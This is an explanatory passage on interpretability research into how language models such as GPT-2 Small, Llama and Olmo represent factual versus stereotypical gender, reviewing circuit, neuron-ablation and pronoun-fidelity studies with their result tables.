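Nanda, who now leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has become less hopeful about the goal behind his list of problems. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the ambition of fully understanding models "just hasn't worked out very well". He still thinks studying their internals is worthwhile, but he now prefers research that proves useful for a practical task, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model. He also expects some findings to outlast others as models change. General principles, such as the tendency to represent concepts as directions, seem likely to survive, while the way a model represents one particular concept may not. By that standard, the gender directions in heads 9.7 and 10.9 will probably stay relevant longer than the exact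 route through GPT-2 Small.

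## Does the model use the same parts for known gender and for stereotypes?

A language model should predict "she" after "Mary is nice, isn't". Many models also favour "she" after "The nurse said that", although nothing in the sentence gives the nurse's gender. Researchers call the gender of words such as "woman" and "brother" factual because it is part of the word's meaning. They call the gender a model predicts for "nurse" stereotypical. They usually count the gender of first names as factual too, though a name is only a strong clue to someone's pronoun.

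If the model used separate parts for known gender and for stereotypes, a developer could remove the stereotypes without affecting how it handles known gender. If it uses the same parts for both, a change that makes it less likely to choose "she" for the nurse may also make it less likely to choose "she" for Mary.

### Stereotypes in GPT-2 Small

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the occupation prompts that later studies reuse. It also introduced causal mediation analysis to this field. In this method, researchers change a word in the prompt, such as "nurse" to "man", and measure how much of the effect on the pronoun passes through one chosen component.

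Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, used these prompts to find the attention heads behind the stereotype in GPT-2 Small. They combined 17 templates with 299 occupations to make 5,083 sentences. To corrupt each sentence, they replaced the occupation with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. They then used three methods to select the important heads. Causal mediation analysis patched heads one at a time, and ACDC removed edges one by one. Their own method, DiffMask+, learned a small set of heads that, when patched together, changed the pronoun most while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

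Five of the top ten heads were the same under all three methods. Three random sets of ten would share even one head only about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't depend much on the method. Most of the heads were in the last four layers, which also contain 9.7 and 10.9, the heads that carry gender to the end of the prompt in the 2023 circuit. Those layers have 48 heads, so a match by layer is weak evidence that the same heads do both jobs. The study also could not have found a counterpart to the first half of the 2023 route, in which heads 4.3 and 6.0 write to "is", because it patched only the last position.

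Chintam and colleagues warn that the choice of data influences which components a search finds. Vig and colleagues had found their most important heads in the middle layers of the same model, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The difference in results may also come from the methods, because Vig and colleagues changed the heads' attention patterns, while Chintam and colleagues changed the heads' outputs.

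Chintam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They let only selected components change. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Components trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts | Perplexity | Gender agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 | 0.95 |
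| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 | 0.97 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 | 0.94 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 | 0.96 |
| Ten DiffMask+ heads | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 | 0.95 |

The first three scores measure bias. Each is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no preference. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Gender agreement is the model's accuracy on a grammar test, where it must, for example, choose "herself" over "himself" for a woman.

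Training the DiffMask+ heads gave the best CrowS-Pairs score but barely changed WinoBias. It also raised perplexity much less than training the whole model did. Training ten random heads raised perplexity by about the same small amount, so the smaller increase came from changing fewer components rather than from choosing the right ones.

Gender agreement stayed at 0.95, which suggests that a developer can reduce a stereotype without harming how the model handles factual gender. But this was not a demanding test, because the stereotype shrank only slightly. The model still preferred the stereotypical pronoun 81% of the time, even on the prompts used to find the heads.

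### Swapping circuits between tasks

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) compares the two kinds of gender directly by putting different subjects into the same sentences. The expected pronoun is "she" after "The woman is nice, isn't", "Mary is nice, isn't", "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", but only the nurse example relies on a stereotype. The benchmark includes 30 tag questions and prompts such as "The nurse said that". It cites the 2023 circuit and takes its 20 names from that project.

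Veloso and Schütze studied Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, which have roughly 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. For each kind of subject, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They measured cross-task faithfulness by running the circuit for one task on prompts from another. If the circuit for "nurse" also works for "Mary", it must include most of what the model needs for names. The table shows the results for pronouns in Llama.

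| Circuit found on | Tested on "woman" | Tested on names | Tested on "sister" | Tested on "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "woman" | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Words like "sister" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Words like "nurse" | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The stereotype circuit recovered 0.97 of the name task, slightly more than the name circuit did. The name circuit recovered 0.71 of the stereotype task. The two circuits shared 60% of the components that appeared in either one, but only 40% of the edges, so they connect many of the same parts in different ways.

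Veloso and Schütze report that circuits found on names generally transfer worst to other tasks. The pronoun results in Llama only partly fit this pattern. The name circuit's score fell by a quarter from names to occupations, but the circuit for words like "woman" did worse than the name circuit on "sister" and "nurse". The 2023 circuit also came from names, so it may well leave out connections that GPT-2 Small uses for other subjects.

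Whether the model had to answer with a pronoun or name a gender mattered more than whether the gender was known or stereotyped. Llama's pronoun circuits averaged 0.85 across the pronoun tasks, but 0.46 on prompts that ask the model to name a gender, such as "The gender of the nurse is? Answer:". In Olmo, the averages were 0.95 and 0.73.

### Removing neurons

Veloso and Schütze also tried to delete the stereotype. They ranked the neurons inside the MLPs by how much each contributed to stereotypical answers and set the top 50 to zero. They then compared the probabilities of three answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The table gives the percentages before and after.

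| Model and prompts | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | 67.66 → 47.03 | 28.90 → 23.81 | 3.43 → 29.16 |
| Llama, factual | 91.49 → 79.86 | 7.17 → 12.38 | 1.33 → 7.77 |
| Olmo, stereotypical | 63.66 → 56.26 | 26.62 → 31.11 | 9.72 → 12.63 |
| Olmo, factual | 90.07 → 82.80 | 7.95 → 13.49 | 1.98 → 3.71 |

After the deletion, most of the probability that Llama's expected answer lost on stereotypical prompts went to neutral words, as a developer would want. But Llama also became less likely to use "she" for a woman. In Olmo, the expected answer lost about seven percentage points on both kinds of prompt, so the deletion reduced correct answers as much as stereotyped ones.

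A benchmark with only stereotypical prompts would not detect this harm. Any fall in the expected answer would be scored as progress, whether the model has stopped stereotyping nurses or become worse at gender in general. Distinguishing the two also requires prompts where the expected answer is correct.

The amount of damage depends on how researchers disable the neurons. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average values instead of to zero, Llama's factual score fell by 3.3 points, but Olmo's fell by 32.5, more than twice the drop in its stereotypical score.

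They also looked for neurons that mattered only for stereotypes. Removing 50 of these changed no predictions, and the probability of the stereotypical answer rose slightly, from 67.67% to 67.96%. This suggests that there is no separate set of stereotype neurons. The test may have been too weak to find one, though, because excluding the shared neurons probably also excluded the strongest ones.

Some of the neurons may have little to do with gender. In another experiment, Veloso and Schütze removed the top five neurons from Olmo and counted the kinds of words among its ten most likely predictions for each stereotypical pronoun prompt. The number of personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while the number of verbs rose from 232 to 344. These neurons seem to help the model predict that some pronoun comes next, and Nanda suspected that much of the 2023 circuit does the same.

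### Does a shared part mean a shared computation?

Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual and stereotypical gender are "severely entangled". The deletion results support this in a practical sense, because removing the obvious neurons harms both. The overlap between circuits is weaker evidence, partly because of how Veloso and Schütze built the corrupted prompts.

To find the stereotype circuit, they replaced words like "nurse" with words that are male by definition. Suppose one head carries the gender of words like "man" and does nothing for "nurse". In the corrupted run, this head signals "male". If the circuit leaves the head out, that signal remains and pushes the model towards "he". A circuit that recovers "she" therefore has to include the head, even though the model doesn't use it for "nurse". Some of the overlap with factual circuits comes from this choice of comparison. Chintam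 and colleagues made the same kind of replacement. Replacing "nurse" with "carpenter" would be a better test, because the gender associated with both words is a stereotype.

The swap can also inflate the scores, as in the earlier Lina example. Vig and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives "she" 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", but 2.4% and 31.5% after "The man said that". The logit differences in favour of "she" are about 2.0 and −2.6, so a circuit with no preference for either pronoun would still have a faithfulness of 2.6 / 4.6, or about 0.57. If the scores in Llama work the same way, the name circuit may reproduce only a little of the stereotype despite its score of 0.71 on "nurse".

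Some overlap is also inevitable because both tasks produce the same word. One neuron in Olmo's last layer lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman", and it affects pronoun predictions after names, factual words and stereotypical words. The model could learn "nurse" and "Mary" in separate places and still use the same last step to produce "she". In that case, a developer could weaken the link between "nurse" and "female" where the model processes the occupation, without changing the last step.

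A finer comparison asks whether two tasks use the same directions inside a component. Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, traced tasks backwards through a model's weights to find these directions, using the difference between "she" and "he" from the 2023 project as an example. For one attention head, the direction is

y = (W_U W_OV)ᵀ n

Here n stands for "she" minus "he", W_OV is the matrix the head applies to the information it gathers, and W_U converts the result into logits. The more the head's input points along y, the more the head favours "she". A second task gives a second direction for the same head, and the coupling coefficient compares them:

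C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / ‖y₁‖²

If C is 0.5, an input that raises the first task's score by 2 should raise the second's by 1 on average. If C is 0, the head contributes to both tasks, but raising the first task's score should not change the second's on average.

Dunefsky and Cohan report that their model used the same features to predict a pronoun from a name as to predict an occupation from a name. This is better evidence of a shared computation than a list of shared heads. But they tested how the model predicts a stereotypical job from "Mary", and it could predict "she" from "nurse" in a different way.

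We also can't infer from Llama and Olmo whether GPT-2 Small uses the same parts for both, because even those two models differ. The gender connections in Llama's middle layers mostly involve attention heads, while Olmo's mostly involve MLPs. Chintam and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for the parts involved in the stereotype but not for those involved in factual gender, so their study doesn't measure the overlap.

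### When the prompt already contains a pronoun

Models also have to use the pronoun that a text gives for someone, even when a stereotype suggests another. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with prompts that introduce a technician who uses "they", then a customer who uses "she", and then return to the technician. A model correctly answers "they" if it has bound that pronoun to the technician, but answers "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun and "he" if it follows the stereotype.

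For each of these three mechanisms, they looked for directions in the residual stream that control the answer. They replaced the values along those directions with values from another prompt and checked whether the model now gave the pronoun that the mechanism predicts. They found such directions for all three mechanisms in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The directions for recency were distinct, but those for binding and stereotype tended to work and fail on the same data. The models therefore seem to use some of the same space for the pronoun that a text gives the technician and the one they would guess.

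OLMo-2 1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, so what the study calls a stereotype is closer to a default pronoun in that model.

Patching individual heads suggested two routes for copying a pronoun. One retrieves the pronoun that belongs to the occupation and depends on a few heads. Disabling 11 of them in OLMo-2 1B cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, though in Llama-3.1-8B it had no more effect than disabling random heads. The other route repeats the latest pronoun and is usually spread over many heads. The two routes can compete. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling a single head on the second route raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

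Trinley and colleagues argue that binding and stereotype share the first route. Their patching doesn't establish this, because in their example the technician's stated pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotype. They also used only 50 prompts when finding the heads and 50 when disabling them.

The study also covers "they", which Nanda's problem included but the 2023 circuit did not. The table shows how often four of the models chose the stated pronoun, first without the sentence about a second person and then with it.

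| Model | "He" | "She" | "They" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.6% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 24.4% | 100.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.8% / 88.7% | 90.4% / 71.4% | 94.6% / 81.1% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 78.4% / 62.5% | 72.5% / 61.9% | 15.1% / 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.4% / 90.5% | 53.3% / 34.5% | 13.3% / 3.7% |

Llama seems to fall back on "they" when its prediction is uncertain. With a second person in the text, it chose "she" correctly only 24% of the time, so its near-perfect score on "they" probably doesn't mean that it keeps track of people well. OLMo-2 1B and Qwen rarely choose "they", even when the text mentions nobody else.

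Most of this research treats gender as binary, and all of it uses English text. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that leaving out neutral pronouns helps erase non-binary people, and they don't know whether their results hold in languages with grammatical gender. Chintam and colleagues raise similar concerns about their sentence pairs. Trinley and colleagues include "they" but leave out newer pronouns such as "xe", which models usually split into several tokens.

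Most of the evidence on "they" in GPT-2 comes from a side experiment by Vig and colleagues. In a smaller, distilled version of the model, "they" had a probability of only 0.2% to 4.2% after prompts like "The accountant said that". These probabilities are hard to interpret because "they" could refer to the accountant or to people the accountant is talking about. In GPT-2 Medium, the neurons that affected "they" were spread more evenly across the layers than those for "he" and "she", which Vig and colleagues took as a sign that the model had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.
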